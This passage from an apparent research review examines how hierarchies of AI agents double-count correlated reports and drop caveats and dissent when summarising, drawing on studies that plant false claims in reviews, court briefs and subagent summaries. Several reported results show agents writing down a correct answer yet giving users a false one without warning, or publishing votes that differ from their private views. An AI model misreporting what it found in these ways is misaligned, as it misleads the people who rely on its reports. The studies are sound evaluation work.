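Only the last term shrinks as reports accumulate. The part of the reading error that the workers share, g × n, acts like a second error in the source, so the precision can never exceed 1 / (s + g × n). In the bus example, this error remains if every worker tends to read "up to a fifth" as "a fifth". The table shows how many independent reports would be as informative as a given number of reports from one source when s = n = 1. The right-hand column uses a correlation of 0.72, close to the value Bara measured.

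| Reports from one source | Worth if reading errors are unrelated | Worth if reading errors correlate at 0.72 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.08 |
| 4 | 1.60 | 1.12 |
| 9 | 1.80 | 1.14 |
| 32 | 1.94 | 1.16 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 1.16 |

The pattern is similar for true-or-false verdicts. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each is right 65% of the time. The answer is three if their errors are unrelated, 1.70 if the errors have a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and one if the reports are copies. The effective-number formula gives 1.88 at 0.3 and 1.36 at 0.6, so it slightly overstates the value of reports that agree. Each extra report also adds much less than the one before. At a correlation of 0.3, the second adds about half as much as the first, and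 the third adds less than a fifth as much as the first.

### Thirty-two reports on one memo

Bara tested these predictions with more than 20,000 calls to a small language model. The model read short memos about the quarterly revenue of fictional companies, so it could not have learned about them in training. Each memo gave one division's revenue, a second division's as a percentage of the first, and a third's as growth over the previous quarter, but not the total. The model had to work out the three figures and add them up. To create an error in the source, Bara randomly shifted each memo's figures from the company's true revenue.

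A statistical formula then combined the reports into an estimate with a 95% interval, a range that should contain the true revenue in 95% of cases. The interval's coverage is the share of cases in which it actually does. One version of the formula assumed that all reports were independent, and another used the shared-source model with unrelated reading errors.

In the main experiment, Bara used 300 companies with one memo each and increased the number of reports on each memo from 1 to 32. When the interval formula assumed independent reports, coverage fell from 0.940 to 0.263, because the intervals kept narrowing while the estimates hardly improved. Averaging 32 reports reduced the error variance only from 9,177 to 7,510, whereas averaging independent reports would have reduced it to about 1/32 of the single-report value. With the shared-source formula, coverage never fell below 0.850.

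A second experiment kept the number of reports at 16 and increased the number of memos, each with its own separate source error. With one memo, coverage was 0.400 for the formula that assumed independence and 0.860 for the other. The gap closed as the number of memos rose, and with 16 memos both formulas reached 0.927. The overconfidence therefore came from treating reports on the same memo as if each were based on a separate one, not from the number of reports.

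The shared-source formula still fell short of 95% because the model kept repeating its reading errors. On 100 other companies, Bara estimated the correlation between these errors at 0.719. The variance was about 2,519 for the source error and about 5,108 for the reading error. With that correlation, reports on one memo are worth at most 1.2 independent reports, compared with 3.0 if the reading errors had been unrelated.

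A formula that allowed for this correlation had coverage between 0.940 and 0.953 at every number of reports. Bara calls this result exploratory because the decision to test the correlation came after the simpler formula had failed. The correlation came from separate data, so the formula is less likely to have merely fitted the cases it was supposed to explain.

These figures come from one small model and one kind of synthetic memo. The task may also have encouraged repeated mistakes, since every reader of a memo had to do the same sum. Bara considered a larger model but could not control the randomness of its answers, and so could not use it to produce independent repeat readings. A stronger model would probably get most of the sums right, but its reports on one memo would then be almost identical, and counting them as independent would still be a mistake.

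In Bara's experiments a formula combined the reports, but in many hierarchies the chief is a language model. Shao and colleagues tested four models in that role, showing them six reports, three from each of two sources, and telling them which reports shared a source and how likely each kind of error was. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. At a correlation of 0.3, for example, both treated three agreeing reports from one source as worth 1.70.

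Two smaller models did worse. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated three reports as worth 2.9 even when the stated probabilities implied that the second and third added nothing. GPT-6 Luna gave the reports too little weight and stayed close to its starting probability. A strong model can avoid double counting when it has all the relevant numbers. But the chief in the bus example has only three short messages, and nothing in them shows that the branches share a source.

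All of Bara's workers read the memo themselves, and Bara did not test what happens when one agent's report passes through a chain of others, as it does when branch leads summarise their workers' reports. Xie et al. and Yan et al. followed claims from agent to agent, but they measured how often agents adopted a claim and what the group concluded. None of these experiments measured how overconfident a chief becomes when it sees only the branch leads' summaries.

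## What happens to caveats and dissent when a senior agent summarises?

A senior agent writes its own text from other agents' reports, as branch leads do and the chief often does. Its summary is shorter than the reports and may leave out the information a reader needs to judge how independent those reports are.

### What a summary can leave out

Suppose that each of the three branch leads in the bus example tells the chief only that most of its workers found the claim true. Assume also that the claim was as likely true as false beforehand, and that the nine workers are independent and each right 70% of the time. If all nine found the claim true, the probability that it is true is 0.9995, but if one worker in each branch dissented, the probability is 0.93. The chief receives the same three messages in both cases, so it should settle on 0.98 either way, which is too high if there were three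 dissenters and too low if there were none. Leads could avoid this by reporting the vote counts.

Counts still leave out the dissenters' reasons, which can matter more than the counts. If one worker points out that the department measured the new journey times during the school holidays, that is a reason to doubt the claim however many workers accept it. If the senior agent reports only that eight of nine workers agreed, the objection looks like one worker's mistake.

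Stated limits can also reveal a common source. If all nine workers write that the figure covers a single week in August, they have probably all relied on the same measurement. That clue is lost once the branch leads shorten this to "journey times fell by a fifth". Hu (*Silence Is Endorsement*, 2026) and Kwon (*Explicit, Not Longer*, 2026) found that summaries and stored notes also often omit that a claim is unverified, though this information survives better in a labelled field than in a passing remark.

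*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that language models also tended to under-represent minority positions when summarising human opinions. For the study, 300 people answered each of ten questions about technology and public policy in their own words. *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) describes a similar problem in reviews of scientific studies, where models may drift towards a consensus that the studies do not share.

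Developers of agent systems have done little about this so far. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey of ways to train such systems, calls two methods that combine subagents' results through model-written summaries "lossy and uncalibrated". It finds no method that explicitly models how uncertain the subagents' claims are.

### Testing the senior agent on its own

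An agent that counts votes and an agent that weighs arguments often reach the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't show how the agent arrived at it. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?*, Xie and colleagues dealt with this by preparing the subordinate material in advance. Their benchmark, RI-Bench, gives a senior agent a folder of documents and asks it for a decision, a ruling or a report. The cases come from the public records of three institutions, each of which gives the senior role a duty towards the people below it:

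- In peer review at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, an area chair must weigh the reviewers' arguments and not merely count their votes.
- In the US Supreme Court, a judge must check the lawyers' assertions against the record.
- In a UK parliamentary inquiry, a committee chair must report the witnesses' evidence together with the limits they placed on it.

In the first two settings, Xie and colleagues ran each case twice and changed one feature of the documents between runs, such as which side had the detailed arguments. Eight models played the senior roles in 12,392 episodes. The models could list, search and read the files, and in the median episode the agent opened every file, so most failures probably didn't come from skipping a document.

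Each model worked with two prompts, one that gave only the role and the task and another that added a list of duties. The peer-review and parliamentary figures below are for the shorter prompt, and the effect of adding the duties is reported separately after them.

### Three generic reviews against one detailed review

For the main peer-review test, a language model wrote new reviews of 118 real submissions. Detailed reviews referred to specific content in the paper, while generic ones made only stock remarks. In the control version, three detailed reviews argued for the conference's actual decision and one generic review argued against it. In the adversarial version, three generic reviews argued against the actual decision and one detailed review argued for it. An area chair read the paper, the reviews and the submitting researchers' reply, and made a recommendation. A program chair then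 read the same material and the recommendation, and made the final decision.

In the adversarial version, the final decision went with the generic majority 48% of the time, ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3. Compared with the control version, 441 decisions switched from the conference's own decision to the generic majority's, and none switched the other way.

Siding with the majority is not always a mistake, since the conference may have decided wrongly. Xie and colleagues therefore also gave each model the paper without the reviews or reply. The models disagreed with the conference on 31% of papers, so they would have sided with the generic majority that often without reading its reviews. This leaves 17 percentage points for the net influence of the reviews, since the detailed review favoured the opposite verdict.

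The control changes the interpretation of some models' results. Claude Opus 5 sided with the majority exactly as often as its own reading of the papers would predict, so there is no sign that the majority swayed it overall. GLM-5.3 would have agreed with the majority on 25% of papers by itself, but agreed on 71% after reading the reviews. The table gives these figures for each model, with the results of the parliamentary test.

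| Model | Sided with generic majority | Same decision from paper alone | Sided with majority, duties stated | Dropped both limits | Dropped both, duties stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 35% | 25% | 34% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 47% | 40% | 30% | 44% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50% | 36% | 36% | 45% | 33% |
| GLM-5.3 | 71% | 25% | 33% | 57% | 34% |
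| GLM-5.3-Flash | 43% | 29% | 23% | 65% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 66% | 42% | 27% | 60% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38% | 21% | 29% | 48% | 29% |
| All eight | 48% | 31% | 28% | 47% | 33% |

In a further control, removing every numerical score from the reviews lowered the rate by only 3 points, so most of the effect came from the text. When two detailed reviews opposed two generic ones, the chairs favoured the detailed side more often than their own reading of the paper would predict, whichever position that side took. They could therefore recognise the more specific arguments when the two sides were equal in number. But in a smaller test with 30 papers and four models, the chairs went with the generic side in 28% of decisions when it outnumbered the detailed side by two to one, 53% at three to one and 62% at four to one.

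One model had written all the additional generic reviews, and its instructions fixed in advance which way each would lean. The reviews were therefore not independent assessments of the paper, but the chairs had no way of knowing this.

It is less certain that the chairs were wrong to side with the majority. In a pilot check, two machine-learning specialists read four of the papers and assessed the main points of the detailed dissent and of one generic majority review. Both found the dissenter's points accurate more often: one judged 13 of 16 accurate, against 10 of 16 for the majority review, and the other 11 against 5. But when they compared the two sides as a whole, one specialist found the three-review majority better grounded on all four papers and the other on three. Four papers are too few to settle the question, but chairs that sided with the majority may often have had good grounds.

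Another test used 119 submissions on which the reviewers had split three to one, and kept their real scores. Moving the detailed reviews from the majority to the minority side changed only 20 of 711 decisions. The chairs may still have considered the arguments, since the real majority usually agreed with the conference's decision and the submission itself may have supported the majority's view.

### A second senior agent

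The program chair was supposed to check the area chair's work and had all the material it needed to reach its own view. In the adversarial version, its decision matched the area chair's recommendation in 933 of 944 cases. Even when the longer prompt instructed it to overrule any recommendation that merely tallied votes, the two matched in 891 of 939 cases. One model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, produced 28 of those 48 disagreements.

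Xie and colleagues conclude that whatever the area chair does with the majority view reaches the final decision almost unchanged. They did not test a program chair that decided without seeing the area chair's recommendation, so it is unclear how much of the chairs' agreement came from deference. Both chairs ran on the same model and read the same files, so they would often have agreed anyway. The program chair's agreement adds little support for the area chair's verdict, whether it came from deference or from these similarities. A chief that receives only a branch lead's summary is even less able to check the lead's conclusion, because it can't consult the original reports.

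### An error that the record refutes

The court test gave much better results. For each of 120 Supreme Court cases, Xie and colleagues inserted a false procedural fact into one side's arguments, usually about what the lower court had decided, and left the correct record in the folder. Across both prompts, the judge repeated the false version as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings (2.9%), and three of the eight models produced 81 of these. The true rate may be lower, because a language model did the scoring and a majority of human annotators agreed with it on only 5 of the 15 sampled rulings it had flagged.

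This error was fairly easy to catch because the task instructions asked the judge to begin with the history of the case, including the lower court's decision, which was usually the fact in dispute. The models may also have remembered some cases from training.

With the shorter prompt, 86% of rulings gave the correct fact without mentioning that one side had got it wrong, and only 9% pointed out the error. In a hierarchy, if a branch lead corrects a worker's mistake without mentioning it, a chief who reads only the lead's summary has no reason to doubt that worker's other claims.

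Agents do far worse when they can't consult the source. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to summarise research papers and novels with the help of a subagent. The subagent returned only a five-sentence summary of each document, and in some runs the researchers replaced a central claim in the summary with a false one. One altered summary described the Transformer, the neural-network design behind most language models, as using convolution instead of attention.

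On average, the agents repeated the false claim in 40% of cases, and in 27% of cases even on items they had answered correctly without help. In a related test, the agents answered questions about long documents from a subagent's report, and a false claim in the report determined the answer 95% of the time. The models, tasks and errors differed from those in the court test, so the missing source text may not explain the whole gap. But many chiefs, like these agents, have a summary and nothing to compare it with.

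Yang and colleagues looked at the models' written reasoning, where it was available, in tests with subagents and other tools. In it, agents sometimes questioned a result or even wrote down the correct answer, but still gave the user the false one, and they rarely added a warning. A chief that received such an answer from a branch lead would not learn of the lead's doubts.

### Limits that witnesses placed on their claims

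In the parliamentary test of caveats, Xie and colleagues took one main factual claim from each of two opposed witnesses in each of 120 real inquiries. They rewrote each claim to include two limits, for example that the figure came from a small sample and that it applied only to one region. They then counted how often a report that cited the claim left out both limits.

With the shorter prompt, this happened to 47% of the cited claims, with rates ranging from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 65% for GLM-5.3-Flash. More than half of the claims did not appear in the reports. In 415 of the 960 reports, the chair cited only one of the two witnesses, so a reader would see evidence for only one side.

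The rate depends heavily on what counts as keeping a limit. Three people labelled a sample by hand, and their majority verdict gave the same 47% as the scoring model, but their individual figures ranged from 14% to 85%. The test is therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how many caveats a committee's report would lose.

The result matters more when there are several layers of summary. If each layer independently dropped both limits from 47% of the claims it passed on, only 28% of the claims that survived two layers would still have either limit. This is only an illustration, because Xie and colleagues tested a single layer. A second layer might drop the limits less often because its input is shorter, or more often if it had less room.

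### What stating the duties changed

The longer prompt told the area chair to weigh arguments by the quality of their evidence and to address serious minority concerns. With these instructions, the share of decisions that went with the generic majority fell from 48% to 28%. That is slightly below the 34% now expected from the models' own reading of the papers, so on net the majority no longer swayed decisions.

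The duties also changed decisions that needed no correction. In the control version, where the majority had written the detailed reviews, agreement with the majority fell from 99% to 91%. It fell from 99% to 84% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 97% to 83% for GPT-5.6 Luna. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing in the adversarial version because it had shown no net pull towards the majority without the duties, but its agreement in the control version still fell from 98% to 92%. For GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, the duties greatly reduced the pull of the generic majority without lowering agreement in the control version. A developer would need to test such a prompt on the particular model, with both good and bad majorities.

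In the other two settings, the duties mostly helped. Judges pointed out the planted error in 25% of rulings instead of 9%, though they repeated it as often as before. Committee chairs dropped both limits from 33% of cited claims instead of 47%. Part of this fall could have come from citing different claims, so Xie and colleagues also compared the 723 claims that reports cited under both prompts. Adding the duties restored limits to 139 of these and removed them from 51. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B did not improve.

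The benchmark tests what a senior agent does with prepared documents and has no comparison outside a hierarchy, so it does not show whether the senior role causes these failures or whether the same model would treat the documents the same way if a user supplied them. The senior agents also could not send questions back to the reviewers or witnesses, as a real chief might be able to do.

### A false story with a large following

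In another experiment, the agents wrote the reports themselves. In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) set up a news team of agents to decide whether a story was true. The story was false, but well-known outlets had spread it widely and it had many likes and views. The correction had appeared only on specialist sites with few readers.

Ten agents assessed a false story. Seven searched quickly and trusted popular, well-known sources, while three checked more slowly and looked at expertise and where the information came from. All ten saw one another's messages, and a summary agent gave a verdict in each of five rounds. Its instructions were to summarise the evidence and decide, and did not mention following the majority. In six of ten runs, its final verdict was that the story was true.

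Huang and colleagues suggest conformity with the majority as one possible explanation, but ten runs without a comparison group can't establish that. The false story also had better-known sources and more readers, and a summary agent might have accepted it for those reasons even if the two camps had been equal in size. Agreement among the seven quick searchers was weak evidence of truth, because the team's design had them all judge sources by fame and popularity. One of the remedies Huang and colleagues propose is to require a minority report, so that the counter-evidence reaches the reader even when the majority rejects it.

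A second experiment by the same group did vary which side had the majority. Agents debated how to fix a faulty smartphone. Analysts who had read customer reviews argued for slowing the processor down, and engineers who had run diagnostics argued for repairing the software, which was the right answer. When seven analysts faced three engineers, a moderator whose instructions favoured the software repair had switched to the analysts' side by the final round in all four runs. With seven engineers and three analysts, a moderator that began on the wrong side switched to the right one in three of four runs.

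### Facts that only one agent holds

The minority in the news experiment stated its case, but sometimes the decisive facts never come up, or come up once and have no effect. Psychologists study this with hidden-profile tasks, in which the facts everyone knows favour the wrong option, while facts known only to individual members favour the right one. In the bus example, every worker might know the press release, but only one might know the dates of the comparison and only another the school calendar. The claim would look sound to each of them, and they could find the flaw only by checking the dates against the calendar.

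*Consilience* (2026) cites research from the 1980s onwards in which people in groups repeated facts they shared more than facts only one of them had. It also describes HiddenBench (2025), a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks on which 15 language models persistently failed to combine their private evidence. Models that were larger or better at reasoning in general did not reliably do better.

Newer models still have the problem, with one exception. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of four agents discussed choices between two options, such as which candidate to hire, and then voted. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 gave the better option a majority in about 85% of 400 episodes, while groups running the other models did so in only 17 to 36%. Random voting would do so 31% of the time, since a two-two tie does not count.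 A single agent with all the facts chose the better option almost every time, so the other models' groups mostly failed at sharing and using the facts, not at judging them.

These agents were peers, and no chief read their reports. A chief that received every worker's facts in full might do about as well as the single agent. But if each branch lead passes on only what most of its workers mention, the summaries will favour shared facts, as the discussions did, and the branches will agree because they have all kept the same evidence.

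Agents may also withhold their dissent. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) separates what an agent thinks from what it tells the group by having every agent give both a private and a published answer in each round of discussion. Where the two answers differ, the published votes overstate the group's agreement before anyone has written a summary.

Anthropic warns against attributing all this simply to a lack of scepticism. In a companion experiment, an agent relied on reports from four scouts, one of which sometimes lied, and needed to be more suspicious of them. In the hidden-profile tasks, the group needed to trust a single member whose facts contradicted the apparent consensus. Making agents more sceptical across the board would help in the first case and hurt in the second. Similarly, the stated duties in RI-Bench weakened the influence of both generic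 and well-argued majorities. Anthropic also reports that every model it tested understands in the abstract that consensus is not necessarily evidence, but does not act on this unless prompted.

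## Can a chief agent tell copies from independent confirmations?

A chief can discount agreement correctly only if it knows whether the agreeing workers did separate work. Their reports do not always contain that information.

### One input with two right answers

Bara proves this with the earlier example of two agreeing reports, each correct with probability 0.7. The right answer is 0.70 if the second report is a copy and about 0.845 if it is independent. A rule that uses only the two reports has the same input in both cases, so it must give the same answer. The right answers are 0.145 apart, so any single answer is off by at least half that in one of the cases. The best compromise is 0.772, which is 0.072 too high for copies and 0.072 too low for independent reports.

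For workers with accuracy p, the unavoidable error is

p(1 − p)(2p − 1) / (2 × [p² + (1 − p)²]).

When a chief can't tell whether two agreeing reports are copies or independent, the error it can't avoid is greatest, at about 0.075, if the workers are right about three-quarters of the time. More reports make this error larger. With nine agreeing reports of accuracy 0.7, the correct probability is 0.70 if they are copies and 0.9995 if they are independent, so a chief that gives the same answer in both cases must be wrong by at least 0.15 in one of them.

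A chief that knew the second worker copies half the time could still make a sensible guess of 0.75. That would be right on average over many claims, though too high for every copy and too low for every independent report. But the chief would have to learn the rate of copying from something other than the two reports. Bara accepts that similar wording can be a clue to copying, and the proof shows only that no rule works in every case.

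### What thousands of votes leave open

A chief could also keep the workers' votes on thousands of past claims and look for patterns. Chang and Zhang (2026) show in *Multi-Agent Screening* that even an unlimited record of such votes may not reveal whether the workers tend to be right together or wrong together.

The result assumes that the agents' outputs depend on the truth only through a shared representation, meaning the features of a claim that the agents pick up. Suppose the nine workers approve any claim that comes from an official body and appears in several newspapers. They would cast the same votes whether 90% or 10% of such claims were true, so the chief cannot use any statistic computed from the votes to determine which is the case.

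Chang and Zhang also derive a minimum error rate. Let η be the share of true claims among those that look alike to the agents. No way of combining the votes can have an error rate below the smaller of η and 1 − η, averaged over all claims. In this example the minimum is 10%, however many workers the system adds, provided they all notice the same features. Dietrich and List's jurors face the same kind of limit, and under this assumption no one could tell from their votes how severe it is.

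Some statistical methods estimate each voter's error rate from the pattern of agreement, without any known answers. Chang and Zhang point out that such a method finds whatever hidden category the votes follow, and that the votes alone are not enough to tell whether this category is the truth. The assumption that the workers share a representation would fail if one of them learned about the claim another way, such as by timing the buses itself. If none did, someone has to check a sample of the answers.

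To tell copies from independent confirmations, a chief agent needs either clues in the text or information from outside the reports. Handling copies requires three abilities: inferring which reports share an origin, taking stated origins into account, and calculating how much weight a group of dependent reports deserves. Researchers have mostly tested these abilities separately, and a model that has one may lack another.

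### Inferring the origin from the wording

One common defence merges reports that look alike. Bara tested a program that turns the reasons in each report into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. The program groups reports whose embeddings are close enough, averages the estimates within each group, and treats the groups as independent sources.

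The test used four reports on each of 200 fictional companies, with memos like those in Bara's main experiment. In half the conditions, all four reports came from one memo, and in the other half, each came from its own memo. Bara also replaced the reasons in the reports with standard text, which was worded alike in some conditions and differently in others. Wording the standard text differently raised the average number of groups by 1.425. Using four memos instead of one raised it by 0.040, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

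The program merged 62% of the pairs of reports that covered different memos in similar wording, and separated 85% of the pairs that covered the same memo in different wording. Bara tried every merging threshold that would have changed the grouping, and none brought the higher of these two error rates below 85%. Rewording the reports on a single memo also made the final estimates more overconfident, and the coverage of their 95% intervals fell by 12.5 percentage points.

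The test was harsh because the replacement text described only the general form of the task, and the program that wrote it was never given the report in question. The text therefore contained no clue to the memo, which made it almost certain that adding memos would have only a tiny effect. The experiment shows that wording can badly mislead a similarity check, but it does not show how often ordinary reports contain clues to their source.

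In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 for shared sequences of five words. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet, and the true share is probably higher because many of the copied articles were missing from the sample. Most of the links they examined came from news agencies, newspapers with the same owner, or syndication.

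The word-sequence method found 92% of reprints with light edits, such as a missing credit and a shortened ending, but none of 600 rewrites by three language models. Branch leads rewrite everything they receive, so a chief agent that looks for shared phrases would probably miss most copies.

Metales and colleagues had more success with a test that ignores phrasing. It lists the names, dates, figures and quotations in the later of two reports and calculates the share that did not appear in the earlier one:

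novelty = new items in the later report / all items in the later report.

The test classifies the later report as a copy if the novelty is below 0.4. It caught 81% to 91% of the rewrites, depending on which model wrote them, and wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs of independent reports on the same event. When the rewriting model also invented details to make the copy look original, the test caught 74%.

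The test did much worse on articles by human journalists. It identified only 11 of the 63 pairs in which both articles drew on the same source, because a reporter who adapts a press release usually adds names and figures. If the cycling charity in the bus example had quoted its own director and a few local residents, its article could easily have passed for a separate source. The test also has little to compare when a branch lead's message contains no names or figures.

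### Three reprints of a false claim

These were tests of programs. To find out how language models treat copies, Metales and colleagues asked four of them to label 80 false claims about invented people "True" or "False". The models had no prior information about these people, so they had to rely on reports from invented news outlets. The table shows how many claims each model accepted.

| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
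|---|---|---|---|---|
| One report | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three identical, one outlet | 0% | 62% | 100% | 61% |
| Three identical, three outlets | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Ten identical, ten outlets | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three worded differently, three outlets | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three identical, with a note that they share a source | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Three identical, with a table of origins | 42% | 88% | 49% | 1% |

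Without any report, the models accepted at most 1% of the claims. They accepted true claims about invented people at nearly the same rates as false ones, so the figures measure how reports persuade a model, not how well it detects falsehoods. A sign of double counting is that acceptance rises when the second and third reports are word-for-word copies of the first. Accepting a claim because of one report may be too trusting, but it is not double counting.

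Two small models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted far more claims when given three copies of a report than when given one. For Llama 3.2, this increase depended entirely on the outlet names, because it accepted no more claims with three copies from a single outlet than with one report. Both models accepted fewer claims with ten copies than with three. Some of phi4's answers to ten copies exceeded the length limit and were counted as rejections, but excluding them raises its acceptance rate only from 50% to 61%.

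Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every claim after one report, so copies could raise its acceptance rate only slightly. Among the models with more room for an increase, Gemini 2.5 Pro was the least affected by identical copies. Its acceptance rate rose from 64% to 76%, which was not statistically significant. But it accepted every claim when the three reports were worded differently, and agents in a hierarchy routinely reword reports.

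When phi4 could also answer "Unsure", it did so for 68% of claims with one report and 4% with three copies, so forcing a verdict did not cause the effect.

### Using an origin that someone has stated

A chief agent that cannot infer where its reports came from could still use that information if told. In one condition, Metales and colleagues added a note saying that all the reports were reprints of one wire story and amounted to a single source. The note had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4. Gemini 2.5 Flash responded partly when there were three copies and strongly when there were ten, with its acceptance falling from 100% to 20% in the latter case.

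Gemini 2.5 Pro went from accepting 76% of the claims to accepting none. If it had simply counted the copies as one report, it should have accepted about 64%, as it did when it saw a single report. It also rejected all the true claims that carried the note. It seems to have taken the note as a warning about the story. When it could answer "Unsure", it did so for every claim with the note, which is more defensible than rejecting them all.

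A false note that the copies were independent did not significantly raise acceptance for any model. A note that three differently worded reports were rewrites of one story lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 100% to 36%. So a wrong label is more likely to stop this model from accepting a true claim than to make it accept a false one. Kawada and Kellis also found that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives a message, even when nothing in the conversation verifies that source. A chief agent that responds to labels therefore needs reliable records of where reports came from.

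These four models are well behind the strongest now available. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) tested 13 models, including some newer ones, on scenarios in which sources disagreed about a fact. They changed one feature of a scenario at a time and measured how much each model's choices changed. Varying whether the supporting reports rested on independent observations shifted choices by 70.2 percentage points for GPT-5.4, 55.0 for Claude Opus 4.7 and only 0.7 for GPT-6 Sol.

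The low figure for GPT-6 Sol does not necessarily reflect a mistake, because these scenarios had no single right answer. The model relied completely on the sources' past accuracy and reversed its choice whenever Zhang and colleagues swapped the two track records, so independence may have had little effect on its choices. Still, newer models are evidently not always more sensitive to independence.

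Zhang and colleagues also found that a model can recognise a relevant fact without using it. When asked directly, GPT-5.4 always identified the source with the better record, but swapping the sources' records moved its choices by only 6.3 points. A chief agent that can tell whether reports share a source may still fail to use that information when it writes its verdict.

### Removing copies before the judge reads them

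For models that ignore labels, Metales and colleagues tried filtering out the copies instead. Their program groups reports it identifies as copies and shows the judge only the earliest from each group. They tested it on 15,084 real news articles with true or false claims inserted. The judge saw each outlet's name and the inserted sentence, but not the whole article.

| How the false claim spread | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
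|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| Rewrites by a language model | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| Rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |

Acceptance of true claims fell slightly for phi4, by 2.4 percentage points. For Llama 3.2 it fell by 10 points, to only 24%, because repetition had made that model more likely to accept true claims as well.

The figures for reprints are too favourable because the same word-sequence method was used to find those groups of copies. In a simulation that used the method's measured success rate of 92%, phi4 still accepted 33% of the false claims. Each false claim had ten copies. If the method misses each copy independently, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%, and the judge then sees at least two apparent sources. Anyone trying to spread a false claim would therefore gain by sending more copies.

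The figures for rewrites are not circular in that way, but they come from only 20 sets of rewrites by one model. The program missed 6% of the plain rewrites, but it caught all ten in 17 of the 20 sets, so its misses were concentrated in the other three. This concentration helped the judge, because a false claim gains less from a second missed copy than from the first.

A simpler program used no judge and accepted any claim that came from at least two groups. In the simulation, it accepted 57% of the reprinted false claims and rejected half of the true ones, many of which had only one source. Removing copies also does not help when outlets agree on a false story without copying one another.

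### Calculating with a stated dependence

A chief that knows which reports share a source must still work out how much evidence the reports provide together. Shao and colleagues tested this step by giving models all the other information they needed. In each of their 2,976 puzzles, a statement is true or false, and two sources each hold a view on it. Each source produces three reports, which sometimes misstate its view. A short program can calculate the exact probability that the statement is true.

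A single report is right 65% of the time in every puzzle. The puzzles differ in whether the errors come from the source or from the reporting, which determines how strongly the reports' errors are correlated. The probability in the table's fourth column assumes that the statement was as likely true as false beforehand and that the three reports from one source all support it.

| Correlation | Source is right | Report misstates source | Probability after three reports | Worth in independent reports |
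|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 35% | 0.865 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 75% | 20% | 0.741 | 1.702 |
| 0.6 | 69% | 10% | 0.688 | 1.274 |
| 1 | 65% | 0% | 0.650 | 1 |

Each independent report multiplies the odds in favour of the statement by 0.65 / 0.35, or about 1.86, so three multiply them by 6.4. At a correlation of 0, the source is always right and errors come only from the reporting, so each further report helps to correct the others and counts as a full independent report.

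At a correlation of 0.3, three agreeing reports leave almost no doubt about what the source believes. But the source is right only 75% of the time, so the probability that the reports are correct cannot exceed 0.75. The three reports raise it to 0.741, multiplying the odds by about 2.87, as much as 1.702 independent reports would.

At a correlation of 0.6, the limit is lower and the first report already comes closer to it. At a correlation of 1, the reports always match the source, so the second and third add nothing.

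The correlation matters only when a source's reports agree. If they split two to one, the dissenting report cancels one of the majority reports, and the remaining evidence is worth exactly one independent report for the majority side.

In tests where the models had the starting probability, the error rates, the correlation and the origin of every report, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol weighed the reports almost perfectly. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave too much weight to agreement, and GPT-6 Luna gave too little weight to the reports.

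Shao and colleagues also replaced one report with either an exact copy or a paraphrase of another. The two strong models' answers differed by at most 0.0006 between these versions. The models were told where the reports came from, so they did not need to judge by wording. Gemini 2.5 Pro had found paraphrased news reports more convincing than identical ones, but in that case it had not been told where the reports came from.

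A real chief rarely has such exact information. Shao and colleagues therefore ran an exploratory test that withheld the error rates and the correlation and instead described the dependence in words, at one of four levels. The models were still told how accurate a single report was and which reports shared a source. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the exact answer in 319 of 998 puzzles and GPT-6.1 Sol in 435, whereas both had matched it in all 998 when given the numbers. Nobody could be expected to find the exact answer without the numbers, but both models still gave agreeing reports relatively less weight when the dependence was stronger.

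### Telling a model to count each source once

*LEAP* (2026), a method for forecasting with language models, uses a simpler remedy that avoids the calculation. It groups evidence that shares a source, such as several web pages that quote one report, and keeps one item from each group.

Shao and colleagues tested a rule of this kind by instructing the model, in its prompt, to use only the earliest report from each source and ignore the others. The rule is right when the other reports are copies, but when all six reports are independent, it discards four of them.

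Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction perfectly, and their answers got worse whenever the reports were not copies. With independent reports, the average squared difference between their answers and the exact probability rose from almost zero to 0.044. This is a typical error of about 0.21, such as answering 0.65 instead of 0.86.

The instruction's effect on Claude Haiku 5.5 depended on how correlated the reports were. With independent reports, the instruction raised the model's squared error from 0.014 to 0.043. With copies, which the model had been counting almost in full, it lowered the error from 0.031 to 0.001. The instruction began to help at a correlation somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6.

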